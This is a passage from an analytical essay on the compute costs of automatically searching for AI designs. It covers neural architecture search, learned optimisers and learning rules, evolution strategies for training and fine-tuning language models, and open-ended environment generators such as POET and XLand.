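Here g is the yearly growth of compute in orders of magnitude. Slower growth lengthens the lag. For 12,800 candidates, the lag is 5.9 years if compute grows 5x a year and 24 years if it grows 1.49x a year.

The lag matters much less if small tests are good enough to pick a design. If each of 12,800 candidates gets 1/12,800 of the compute of a full-sized run, the whole search uses as much compute as one full-sized run. Finding and then training the best design therefore takes only twice as much compute as training an existing design. Most work on architecture search has tried to reduce the compute each test needs.

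### The first large searches

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller specified each architecture as a series of choices, such as the size and number of the filters in each layer. Zoph and Le then trained that network for 50 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. The network's accuracy on 5,000 images held back from training served as the controller's reward, so the controller gradually became more likely to make choices that had led to accurate networks.

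The search trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs, the chips that most researchers use for neural networks. Its best design, after the researchers enlarged it, misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test images. The best hand-designed network in their comparison misclassified 3.46 per cent, so the search roughly matched human designers.

Zoph and Le didn't report how long their search took, and later accounts differ. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) gives 28 days, which is probably the best figure because Zoph and Le both worked on that paper. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) gives three to four weeks, and a later survey with the same main title (2023) gives two weeks. At 28 days, the search used 22,400 GPU-days, or about 42 GPU-hours per candidate.

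Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues reduced the computation needed by having their controller design two small modules, called cells, instead of a whole network. People decided how to stack copies of the cells. The search took 500 GPUs four days. The team searched only on CIFAR-10, then built a larger network from the same cells and trained it on ImageNet, where it classified 82.7 per cent of images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published hand-designed network.

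*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) used evolution to search the same set of cells and found AmoebaNet, the record-holder that Clune cited. The program kept a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle it drew 25 of them at random, copied the most accurate one with one small random change, trained the copy and added it to the population. It then removed the oldest network, regardless of its accuracy, which stopped the search from settling too early on designs that looked promising. The search went through 20,000 networks and took 450 GPUs about a week. Evolution ended with about the same accuracy as the controller method but got good results sooner.

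### How weight sharing avoids the multiplication

These searches trained thousands of networks, recorded one score for each and threw the trained weights away. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, a method that reuses the weights. ENAS treats every candidate as a path through one large network that contains all the possible operations. Each operation has a single set of weights, shared by every candidate that includes it.

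For one pass through the data, ENAS repeatedly picks a candidate and adjusts the shared weights that the candidate uses. It then keeps the weights fixed and trains the controller, scoring each candidate on a small batch of held-back images. A new candidate needs no training of its own at this stage because its parts were already trained in earlier candidates. ENAS alternates between these two steps, and at the end the researchers train only the chosen architecture from scratch.

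The search then takes about as much computation as training one large network, however many candidates that network contains. When Pham and colleagues used ENAS to search for whole networks, it took about seven hours on one GPU to choose one of about 10^29 possible designs. They calculated that Zoph and Le's search had used more than 50,000 times as much computation.

*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) removed the controller as well. At each connection in the cell, the program runs all the candidate operations and adds up their results in adjustable proportions. Because the proportions are ordinary numbers, gradient descent can adjust them as it adjusts weights. The program changes the weights to reduce errors on the training images and the proportions to reduce errors on held-back images. An exact method would retrain the weights completely after every change in the proportions. DARTS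 approximates this with a single training step, which avoids most of the inner loop's computation. When the search ends, the program keeps the operations with the largest proportions and drops the rest.

| Search | Networks trained separately | GPU-days | GPU-hours per network (arithmetic) | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 12,800 | 22,400 | 42 | 3.65% |
| NASNet, the cell search | About 20,000 | 2,000 | 2.4 | 2.65% |
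| AmoebaNet | 20,000 | 3,150 | 3.8 | 2.55% |
| ENAS, searching for cells | None during the search | 0.5 | – | 2.89% |
| DARTS | None during the search | A few | – | 2.76% |

The GPUs came from different generations and the final training methods differed, so small differences in the table mean little. Shake-Shake, a hand-designed network, reached 2.56 per cent error with similar training, though it had about eight times as many weights as the searched cells.

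Weight sharing is the best evidence that an outer loop doesn't have to multiply the inner loop's compute by thousands, but it has limits. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that the procedure may never settle on a solution, and that shared weights keep each architecture from reaching its best performance because they are a compromise between all the architectures that use them. The network containing all the candidates is also larger than any one of them, which is a problem if a single candidate already fills the largest available computer. The method also depends on the candidates having parts in common and learning by the same rule. If candidates differ in how they learn, weights that one of them has trained may be useless to another.

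### How well random search did

A search can succeed because it is good at finding the best designs or because people have given it a set in which most designs are good. Researchers can tell which by comparing the search's result with the best of a random sample from the same set.

In the 2016 search, the controller clearly beat random choice. When Zoph and colleagues repeated the comparison with cells, random search was only slightly worse than the controller, and they concluded that they had designed the set of possible cells well. They had built the cells from operations already common in published networks, and they had fixed the overall layout themselves after noticing that the best hand-designed networks repeated the same modules. Real and colleagues ran evolution, the controller and random search five times each on these cells, and both evolution and the controller did better than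 random search.

Pham and colleagues reported a much larger gap. Cells that they drew at random had an error of 6.77 per cent, while the cells that ENAS found had an error of 3.54 per cent after the same training. However, they compared ENAS with a single random draw, whereas a random search tries many designs and keeps the best.

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested random search with shared weights, repeating the experiments from different random starting points. According to *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques*, several researchers, including Li and Talwalkar, found that the leading weight-sharing methods did about as well as random search. Li and Talwalkar also reviewed the architecture-search papers from major conferences and found none that could be exactly reproduced. Most of these papers reported only the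 best architecture, apparently from a single run, so readers couldn't tell how much of the result was luck.

These results suggest that much of the credit belongs to the people who defined the set, although they don't show that searching is useless, since even random search tests many designs automatically. The thousandfold saving is therefore weaker evidence about AI-GAs, which are supposed to find designs that people wouldn't have thought of. That requires a much broader set, in which most candidates don't work at all.

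### Searching for learning algorithms

AutoML-Zero, which Google researchers published in 2020, searched a set of this broader kind. Its candidates were short programs made of basic mathematical operations, such as adding vectors and multiplying matrices. Each program had one part that set up its variables, one that made predictions and one that learned from the right answers. An evolutionary search started from empty programs and changed them at random.

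Because almost all such programs are worthless, the search had to test an enormous number of them. It used tiny tasks, such as telling two classes of shrunken CIFAR-10 images apart, so that one processor core could test thousands of programs a second. Even at 1,000 a second, a core can test about 150 million programs in the 42 hours that one candidate took in Zoph and Le's search.

Evolution rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, then added refinements that people also use, such as averaging the weights over time. The best program beat simple hand-designed networks on the search tasks and on other image datasets. So a search with very few built-in assumptions can discover a learning algorithm. But the core of that algorithm had been standard since the 1980s, and the method depends on tests that take a fraction of a second.

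VeLO, another Google project, published in 2022, started from much more human knowledge. It kept gradient descent's calculation of how each weight affects the error, and searched only for an optimiser, the rule that decides how far to move each weight in response. The optimiser was itself a small neural network, and the outer loop adjusted its weights according to how well it trained other networks on a wide variety of small tasks. This took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip), roughly five times as many chip-days as Zoph and Le's search, and the chips were newer.

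On its developers' own benchmark, VeLO usually trained networks faster than standard optimisers, without being tuned for each task. It did worse on models much larger than those it had been trained on, and on much longer training runs. In 2023 Rezk and colleagues tested it independently on an industry benchmark and found that it did need tuning, was no faster than competing optimisers and didn't necessarily reach better results. One of the most compute-intensive published searches for a learning rule therefore produced no clear improvement on rules written by people.

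The most successful search so far, reported by Oh and colleagues in *Nature* in 2025, looked for a reinforcement learning rule. The rule was a neural network, called the meta-network, that determined how learning programs, called agents, changed in response to their experience. A population of agents learned to play 57 Atari video games under the current version of the rule. The search program then estimated how a small change in the rule would have affected the agents' later performance, adjusted the rule in the direction that helped, and repeated the process.

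The resulting rule beat several leading hand-designed ones on the Atari games. It also beat hand-designed rules on some benchmarks not used in the search, which earlier learned rules had mostly failed to do. The rule improved when the researchers gave the search more compute and environments. Clune's argument depends on this kind of improvement, which VeLO's developers had also hoped for.

The amount of computation required is also encouraging. Oh and colleagues reported that the search found its best rule after about 600 million steps of play per game, three times as long as an agent normally trains. Estimating the effect of a change in the rule also takes extra computation at each step, but the outer loop didn't multiply the inner loop's computation by thousands. As with DARTS, gradients saved computation because they indicate which way to change every number in the rule, whereas a score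 indicates only how good a candidate was.

This method improves a learning rule in many small steps from its starting point, so it is unlikely to produce a completely different way to learn. People also chose the meta-network's inputs and the form of its output, which excludes rules that don't fit that form. The games came with ready-made scores to use as rewards, but nobody knows how to write a reliable score for most real tasks. The rule improved as the number of environments grew, so further progress may depend on having many more of them, which is the pillar Clune thought was the hardest.

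### Whether small tests predict large results

A proxy task is a small test that a search uses in place of full-scale training to save compute. All of the searches above relied on proxies. During the AmoebaNet search, each network trained for 25 passes through the data, while the final CIFAR-10 networks were larger and trained for 600. Real and colleagues enlarged and retrained the best 20 networks from each search rather than only the top-ranked one, which takes more compute but gives some protection against errors in the ranking. Pham and colleagues skipped such a step to save compute, and thought this was why ENAS did slightly worse than NASNet.

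Chance is one source of error, and the more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is that the winner was merely lucky. If a network classifies 95 per cent of images correctly, its score on 5,000 held-back images will typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points. Among 20,000 equally good networks with independent errors, the luckiest would appear about 1.2 points better than it was. The real effect is smaller, because all the networks are tested on the same images and tend to fail on the same ones. But the best results in the table differ by only a few tenths of a point, so even a smaller effect could account for the differences.

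A bigger sample of images reduces that error, but it doesn't help if the best design at small scale isn't the best at large scale. Suppose a new design gains on an old one as quickly as the transformer gained on the LSTM, about 1.9-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, and is three times as efficient at full scale. In tests with a thousandth of the compute, its relative efficiency would be 6.9 times lower, so it would look 2.3 times less efficient than the old design, and a search that relied on those tests would reject it.

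The search could test every candidate at several sizes and extrapolate, but then each candidate takes more compute, and the extrapolation may be wrong. Or it could use larger proxy runs. Suppose a reliable proxy run needs a thousandth of the compute of a full-scale run. A search with 10,000 candidates then needs ten times as much compute as the full-scale run. If developers keep making full-scale runs bigger, the proxy runs have to grow with them, and the search will still need ten times as much compute as a full-scale run, however cheap compute becomes.

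Growth in compute greatly helps a search only if a reliable proxy stays the same size. A developer whose compute grows 5x a year can then test five times as many candidates each year. If the proxy has to grow in step with the largest runs, the number of candidates stays the same. The architecture searches suggest that a fixed proxy can work for image classifiers, at least from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. VeLO's trouble with larger models suggests that it works less well for learning rules. There is no evidence either way for general AI, because nobody knows which small test a promising design would pass.

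Human researchers face the same problem, since they also test ideas on small models. But they can reject many ideas by thinking about them and choose which small results to test at a larger scale. A search that is less able to do this has to run more large tests.

### Byrnes's argument that people will design the learning algorithm

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that an automatic search is unlikely to do most of the work of designing general AI. He was criticising a scenario in which an outer algorithm does most of the design of an inner one, which is then generally intelligent without further help. He still expected searches that tune learning rates or choose among architectures to contribute to general AI. He preferred a comparison in which engineers take the place of evolution, the code they write corresponds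 to the human genome, and training corresponds to a person's lifetime of learning.

He thinks automatic search works best for designing programs that take little compute to run, so that the search can test them millions of times, and that are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier fits this description because it can process thousands of images a second and has to contain a great many details about what things look like. A learning algorithm is the opposite, since it can take weeks to run on a large computer but works by fairly simple principles that people can discover.

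People need years to build up a common-sense understanding of the world. Byrnes guesses that each test of an early general learning algorithm, starting from nothing, would take at least weeks or months. If each round of tests takes a month, an outer loop gets 120 rounds in ten years. He argues that programmers would instead look at each result, work out what had gone wrong and change the design themselves.

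Byrnes adds that a test showing only which of two candidates is better provides at most one bit of information, so a slow outer loop can settle dozens of yes-or-no choices but can't write a complicated algorithm from scratch. Keeping the learned knowledge from one version to the next would shorten the tests, but he says people would then have to design how the system stores its knowledge, which is a large part of the overall design.

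Byrnes's remaining argument is about how efficiently the finished system runs. If a search builds everything out of one kind of operation, such as multiplying matrices, it may find a very roundabout way to sort a list or store a record. A programmer who knew the system needed to sort lists would use a method that suits the chip. Byrnes expects the version found by search to run many orders of magnitude slower than the programmer's.

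Commenters challenged each of these points. One complained that Byrnes had ignored Clune's essay, AutoML-Zero and a 2021 evolutionary search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that had rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Byrnes replied that this search had filled in one missing formula in what would be thousands of lines of human-written code. By his calculation, the formula contained at most 104 bits of information, so the search chose from at most 2^104, or about 2 × 10^31, possibilities. The researchers had made sure that known methods were among them.

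Another commenter thought Byrnes was close to defining a learning algorithm as one that people understand, which would make it unsurprising that people designed all of them. GPT-3 can read an article in its prompt and then answer questions about it, and gradient descent produced that ability without anyone designing it. Byrnes replied that this kind of learning is too limited, because the model can't keep building new ideas on old ones without changing its weights. Others suggested that a system could store what it learns in an external memory instead.

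The same commenter doubted that a system found by search would run much more slowly, because people can choose an architecture that suits the hardware and let the search work within it. He expected the slowdown to be well under tenfold for almost any algorithm that people care about, but neither side had measured it.

The work of Oh and colleagues, four years later, counts partly against Byrnes's claim that no automatic search had discovered any well-known learning algorithm, because their rule competes with the best that people have written. Their rule is a neural network, so it is harder to read than the formula found by Co-Reyes and colleagues. Gradients gave the outer loop far more than one bit of information per test, which weakens Byrnes's argument about information in cases where researchers can calculate gradients. His argument about time is harder to answer. An agent can learn an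 Atari game quickly enough for a search to repeat the process many times, but a system that has to learn about the whole world would take too long.

The commenter who defended GPT-3's learning accepted that slow progress in meta-learning was evidence against a search that does everything itself. He thought such a search could still work, but would need something like 10^33 operations instead of 10^28. The lower figure is 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and training runs would reach it in about two years if compute grew 5x a year. Reaching the higher figure would take nine years at that rate, or 36 years if only the price-performance of chips improves. At the energy efficiency projected for 2030, a search of that size would use as much energy as the world now uses in 20 months.

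## The cost of evolutionary search without gradients

DARTS and the search by Oh and colleagues relied on gradients, which an AI-GA can't always calculate. If a candidate learns for months in a simulated world, it may be impractical to trace how a small change in its design would have affected the outcome, so the search has only a final score. AI-GAs don't have to be evolutionary, but evolution strategies are one of the few methods used to train very large neural networks from scores alone. In the worst case, the compute that evolution strategies need grows in proportion to the number of weights. They need far less to adjust a language model already trained with gradients.

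### What a score leaves out

A gradient lists, for every weight in a network, how much the network's error would change if that weight increased slightly. Backpropagation calculates the whole list by working backwards through the network from the error, which takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. For a network with a billion weights, one forward run followed by backpropagation therefore produces a billion numbers, using about as much computation as three forward runs.

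Each run of a network produces a single score. To calculate how changing each weight would affect the score, as backpropagation does, a program could change one weight at a time and rerun the network each time. For a network with a billion weights, that would take a billion runs, more than 300 million times as much computation as backpropagation. Evolution strategies instead change all the weights at once, in random directions, and look for a pattern in the scores.

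### The algorithm

The modern version comes from OpenAI, where Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train networks to play video games and control simulated robots. Each round has four steps:

1. Make n copies of the network and add small random numbers, the noise, to all the weights of each copy.
2. Run each copy on the task and record its score.
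3. Multiply each copy's noise by its score and average the results.
4. Move the original weights a little way in that average direction, then discard the copies.

As a formula:

new weights = old weights + α × (1 / (n × σ)) × sum of (score × noise)

Here α is the step size and σ is the size of the noise. If copies with an increased value for a certain weight tend to score well, the average raises that weight. In practice, programs rescale the scores so that low-scoring copies move the weights in the opposite direction from their noise. Salimans and colleagues also tested mirrored pairs, adding the same noise to one copy and subtracting it from another, which makes the average more accurate.

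All the copies contribute to one new set of weights, and none survives to the next round, unlike in the search that found AmoebaNet. With small noise and enough copies, the average points in nearly the same direction as the gradient, so the method estimates a gradient that the program can't calculate.

### Why the number of weights matters

The simplest case is a score that rises steadily in one direction and doesn't change in any other. Suppose the network has d weights, the search tries n random directions, and the true gradient has length 1. The estimate then has a component of about 1 in the right direction. It also has some noise left in each of the other directions, typically about 1/√n, because the random contributions only partly cancel. Together these errors have a length of about √(d/n). The cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the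 same way and 0 if they are at right angles, is therefore:

cosine similarity ≈ √(n / (n + d))

With a billion weights and 1,000 samples, the cosine similarity between the estimated gradient and the true gradient is about 0.001, so the estimate is almost entirely noise. A similarity of 0.5 would take about 333 million samples.

Longer steps would make up for this only if the score changed linearly. Real scores curve, so a long step in the wrong directions lowers the score. If the score curves equally in every direction, the best possible step gains only n/(n + d) as much as a step along the exact gradient, which is a millionth as much for the 1,000 runs in the example. Matching one exact step takes about n + d runs in total, or roughly a billion, and using more copies per round hardly changes that total until n gets close to d.

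This penalty also gets worse as models grow. Under the Chinchilla law, the best model size rises roughly with the square root of training compute. If the number of runs evolution strategies needed grew in proportion to the number of weights, a tenfold increase in their compute would achieve only as much as a 4.6-fold increase for gradient descent, so they would fall further behind as computers improved.

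The calculation assumes that every direction matters. Salimans and colleagues pointed out that a network can have many more weights than the problem has dimensions. Giving a simple model every input twice doubles its weights without making the problem harder. Evolution strategies do just as well on the doubled model once the noise and step size are adjusted. Noise in directions that don't affect the score is harmless, so if only k directions matter, k replaces d in the formula for progress. With 30 copies and 100 directions that matter, each step gains 23 per cent as much as an exact one, whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion.

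### What the method saves

Without backpropagation, each run takes about two-thirds less computation. It also needs less memory, since backpropagation has to store the intermediate results of the forward pass.

Machines running an evolutionary search together only have to send each other their scores, because each can recreate the others' noise from a shared random seed. In ordinary training, they send gradients, which have one number for every weight. In one test by Salimans and colleagues, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in about 11 hours on an 18-core machine and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. But extra copies add little once the number of copies, n, is well above the number of directions that matter, k. If 100 directions matter, 1,000 copies achieve 91 per cent of an exact step, and a million can't do much better.

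Evolutionary search can also use a score that doesn't come from a smooth formula. A network can use whole-number arithmetic or call another program, and the reward can arrive only at the end of a long task. Common reinforcement learning methods try random actions at every step, so their gradient estimates get noisier as tasks get longer. Evolution strategies avoid this problem by adding noise to the weights once per run.

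Evolution strategies beat A3C, a well-known reinforcement learning method, on 23 of 51 Atari games and lost on the other 28, using about the same amount of computation. They needed between three and ten times as much play to match A3C on most games. That is much better than the worst case above, partly because A3C had no exact gradient either. Neither method could differentiate the games, so both had to estimate from noisy rewards which changes would help. Evolution strategies are at a much greater disadvantage when backpropagation can calculate an exact gradient, as it can when a language model learns to predict text.

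They also depended on a suitable network. In some games, randomly changed networks always took the same action, so there was nothing to learn from until the researchers changed the networks' design.

### Fine-tuning language models with 30 copies

For the next eight years, researchers mostly used evolution strategies on networks with at most a few million weights. Then Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to fine-tune seven language models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a particular task. The task here was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Training took 500 rounds, each using only 30 copies of the model.

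Evolution strategies were compared with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods for language models. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a question, and backpropagation makes the better answers more likely. All the methods got the same number of tries at the puzzles. Evolution strategies did best on every model, raising accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO. They usually matched the other methods with less than a fifth as many tries.

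Four months later, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same evolution-strategies code on two of the models but used a different implementation of GRPO. Accuracy on Countdown, in per cent, was:

| Model | GRPO, 2025 | Evolution strategies, 2025 | GRPO, 2026 | Evolution strategies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 14.8 | 37.3 | 56.4 | 53.0 |
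| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 14.5 | 16.8 | 37.6 | 15.2 |

The 2026 figures are the best accuracy reached during training, so they may somewhat overstate performance. But GRPO did about three to four times better than before, which suggests that a weak baseline explains much of the original lead. Abdi and colleagues also tested three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons overall, mostly by three or four points.

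*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports a better result for evolution strategies with a newer Qwen model that has 4 billion weights. With 30 copies and 300 rounds, evolution strategies scored higher than GRPO on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. With 100 rounds, they scored higher on three tasks but nearly seven points lower on the chemistry task. So the two methods seem roughly comparable for fine-tuning, and which one scores higher depends on the model and the settings.

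### Why so few copies are enough

By the formula for cosine similarity, 30 copies of a network with 4 billion weights should give an estimate with a similarity of less than 0.0001. Hoy and colleagues found that the changes really are almost all noise. If the weights simply moved at random, the total distance they moved would be:

distance = α × √(number of weights × rounds / copies)

With the experiment's settings (α was 0.00075), the formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 rounds, and the measured distance was 87.3. After 400 rounds, both were 173. GRPO reached similar accuracy after moving only about a hundredth as far.

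The method still works because most of this movement has little effect on the task, while the small useful part accumulates. Qiu and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning a language model has few effective dimensions, and Hoy and colleagues cite later measurements by Liang and colleagues that support this. A pretrained model can already do much of what the task requires, so a few adjustments may be enough.

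However, a direction that doesn't matter for one task may matter for another. When Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown with evolution strategies, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by about 10 per cent from its best level, and kept falling after Countdown had stopped improving. GRPO caused no such decline. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, training on four tasks in turn with evolution strategies reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while GRPO raised it slightly. But on a test of following instructions, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

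*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) questions whether the large movement of the weights causes forgetting, since the evidence comes from a few tasks with little training data. It also finds that a model trained with evolution strategies is more likely than one trained with GRPO to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. But if random movement does damage other abilities, a search for general intelligence can ignore fewer directions than a search for a better Countdown player, and it needs more copies of the model.

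### Making each copy cheaper

Running thousands of different copies of a large model is slow on ordinary AI chips. A chip works fastest when it fetches a set of weights from memory once and uses it for many calculations, but each copy has its own weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows et al., 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that avoids this slowdown by making simpler random changes to the weights.

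A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has about 67 million weights. EGGROLL draws one random number for each input and one for each output, then multiplies each pair to get the noise for the weight connecting them. The chip can then do the main calculation with one shared set of weights and add a small correction for each copy of the model. With large populations, this made training billion-weight models about a hundred times faster, reaching up to 91 per cent of the speed of running the model without training it.

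Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the simpler noise increases the random variation in the estimate by only 0.098 per cent for layers 4,096 units wide, assuming the score is close to linear. They also replaced the mirrored pairs with one test per direction, which improved results in 11 of 14 fine-tuning experiments given the same time, on models with up to 14 billion weights. These methods reduce the computation each run needs, but they don't reduce the number of directions that matter.

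On a recurrent language model with 1.5 billion weights, EGGROLL scored 35 per cent on Countdown, compared with 23 per cent for GRPO on the same chip in the same time. That model suits EGGROLL because it needs little memory for each text, so one chip could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. On a 4-billion-weight transformer, EGGROLL with 2,048 copies averaged 41.4 per cent on five mathematics tests, which only equalled the reinforcement learning scores reported in another team's paper. The largest model, with 14 billion weights, improved from 13 to 30 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition after 12 hours on 32 chips. Sarkar and colleagues had no GRPO result for comparison because GRPO would have needed too much memory.

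### Training a language model from scratch

All of these models had learned language through gradient descent on human text before the evolution strategies started. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a language model from random weights, which is closer to what an AI-GA would have to do if it couldn't use gradients. This small recurrent network had about 4.9 million weights and used only 8-bit integers, so ordinary backpropagation would not have worked on it directly.

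With 1,048,576 copies, the network reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text. A transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained by plain gradient descent on the same amount of text per step, reached 3.58. Evolution strategies can therefore train a language model from scratch, but doing so took about 180 times as many chip-hours as training the transformer. The two networks had different architectures, and developers normally train transformers with Adam, an improved form of gradient descent that would have been harder to beat. Both losses are high by current standards. The 5.8-billion-weight model in the Chinchilla example would have a loss of about 0.8 bits per byte, if a token averages four bytes.

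The number of copies is more informative than the final score. Thirty copies were enough to fine-tune a model with 8 billion weights, but this network, over a thousand times smaller, still improved when the population rose from about 262,000 to a million, provided each step used enough text. Many more directions therefore seem to matter when a network starts with no knowledge. The million copies tested 524,288 mirrored directions, for which the formula for a linear score gives a cosine similarity of about 0.31.

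To keep that similarity in a network with a billion weights, the search would need about 216 million copies. If the extra compute rose in proportion, training would take 37,000 times as much compute as gradient descent, instead of 180 times. Compute would grow by that factor in 6.5 years at 5x a year, or 26 years at 1.49x, but by then gradient descent would be training much larger networks. This extrapolation from one small experiment could be far too pessimistic if larger networks have proportionally fewer directions that matter. Nobody has published a test of using evolutionary search to train a network of that size from scratch.

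Sarkar and colleagues see a use for the method when data is scarce, because a larger population can get more out of the same text. That could become valuable as developers run out of good text. But in their experiments, increasing the population from 262,144 to 1,048,576 made almost no difference when each step used only four sequences of text.

An AI-GA can train its candidates with gradient descent in the inner loop and keep evolution strategies for the outer loop, as VeLO's developers did when they searched for an optimiser. The outer loop then adjusts fewer numbers, but every score requires training a network. Suppose 100 directions matter in the description of a learner, the search uses 30 copies a round, and it has to make as much progress as 1,000 exact gradient steps. By the formula for equal curvature, it would train about 130,000 networks, ten times as many as Zoph and Le did. A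 simpler description would require fewer networks, but people would have to decide what to leave out.

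## The cost of generating training environments

An AI-GA has to generate training environments as well as learners, and Clune thought generating the environments would be the hardest part. In small experiments, programs that invent their own training environments have solved problems that direct training could not. These programs used very little compute by today's standards, but their progress depended on how rich a world people had built for them.

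### Why not reward intelligence directly

A learner acquires only the skills its environment requires, so in a fixed environment it eventually runs out of things to learn. People could keep building new environments, but they would have to choose and order them to suit what the learner can already do. Clune expected this to be slow and expensive.

A program could instead score each environment by how intelligent its learners become, but nearly all early candidates would score zero, as the bacteria would on IQ tests. A reward can also be deceptive, meaning it favours changes that lead away from the goal. In one of Clune's examples, rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have produced the microwave oven, because the technology came from radar research. More compute doesn't correct a deceptive reward, because a faster search only gets stuck in the same place sooner.

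Clune's most promising idea was to reward an environment if agents trained elsewhere learn it faster than new agents do and still have something to learn there. This should rule out worlds that are difficult only because their rules are arbitrary. But it would take a lot of computation, because the program has to train both an experienced agent and a new one to judge a single environment.

### How POET works

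Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, introduced a simpler method, which Clune helped to develop. Its agents are small neural networks that control a two-legged walker in a flat, two-dimensional simulation. The environments are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. POET starts with level ground and an untrained walker, then repeats four steps:

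1. Copy courses whose walkers are doing well, and randomly change the obstacles.
2. Discard new courses that are too easy or too hard. A walker has to score between 50 and 300 on a course for POET to keep it, and POET prefers courses unlike the earlier ones.
3. Train a separate walker on each course, using evolution strategies with 512 copies per round.
4. Test walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the course's own walker, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

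POET had up to 20 courses active at once and retired the oldest to make room for new ones. Wang and colleagues then trained new walkers directly on each of five courses that POET had solved. A walker needed 230 points to succeed, but the best direct attempts scored between 13.6 and 39.6. A walker lost 100 points if it fell, so these walkers had learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles. The reward was deceptive because a walker had to risk falling before it could learn to get across.

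Transfers helped POET avoid such dead ends. In one case, a walker that shuffled along on its knees moved from level ground to a course with small stumps, where it learned to stand up and jump. POET later copied it back to the level course, where it learned to walk faster and with less effort than the original. When Wang and colleagues turned transfers off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category.

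POET's developers also tried a simple curriculum that started on level ground and gradually enlarged the obstacles until they matched a course POET had solved. It often worked for courses in the easiest of three difficulty categories but fell well short in the other two. The curriculum got as many training steps as POET had used on the line of courses leading to its solution. This comparison understates POET's total training because it omits the steps used on other branches.

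All of these tests used courses that POET had already solved. They show that open-ended search can solve courses that direct training can't, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a goal chosen in advance. That is a serious limitation for an AI-GA, because general AI is a particular goal even if the search doesn't aim for it.

### What POET cost and when it slowed down

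A POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The walkers' networks had only about 2,800 weights each, so training them took at most about 3 × 10^15 FLOP. If each core can do 10^10 FLOP a second, the machines could have done about 700 times that much computation in ten days. Transfer tests used some of the remaining capacity, but most of it probably went to simulating the courses and coordinating the cores. Estimates based on animals' neurons leave out this computation.

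Harder courses also took longer to solve. The average rose from 638 rounds in the easiest category to 2,178 in the hardest.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) designed *Enhanced POET* to keep the process going for longer. The original program described a course with a few numbers, such as the width of its gaps, so it could only make new versions of the same obstacles. Enhanced POET draws the ground with a small neural network that can grow more complex, which in principle allows any shape.

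With such varied courses, the program needs a general way to recognise a new kind of challenge. Enhanced POET ranks all its walkers on each course and compares the rankings. For example, a walker that holds one leg high may come last on level ground, where this wastes energy, but first on a course full of stumps. If a new course ranks the walkers in the same order as an old one, it probably tests the same abilities. On the original type of course, this method took 82 per cent more training steps than a hand-made measure to produce the same variety. A stricter rule for transfers saved about 20 per cent.

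Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any walker so far and that the program eventually solved. For the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. For Enhanced POET, it was still rising when the experiment ended after 60,000 rounds, though slightly more slowly after 30,000 because each course took more training. A run of Enhanced POET took 12 days on 750 cores, about 3.5 times as much processor time as the original.

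Wang and colleagues expected this growth to stop too, because a two-legged walker can physically cross only so many kinds of ground. The count also doesn't measure how useful each new skill is. Most walkers were specialists, so a longer run produced more specialists rather than a more general agent.

### Training one agent on billions of games

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a three-dimensional world that DeepMind built to train a single agent with broad abilities. XLand has ramps, movable objects and up to three players. A program generates the terrain and combines simple conditions into games. For example, one player might score by seeing another, who scores by staying hidden.

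Making and checking a new game in XLand takes little computation. The agent and a player that acts at random each play it ten times, and the program keeps the game if the agent usually does better than the random player but rarely scores highly. Those 20 plays take 18,000 steps. During training, an agent got through about 50,000 steps a second on eight of Google's AI chips, so at that speed the check would take less than half a second.

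Without this method of choosing games, performance on the harder test games fell by about 65 per cent. The final agent scored at least once in every test game that a person could solve, and it could play hide-and-seek and capture the flag without having trained on them. Scoring once is a low bar, but the agent's abilities were much broader than those of any POET walker.

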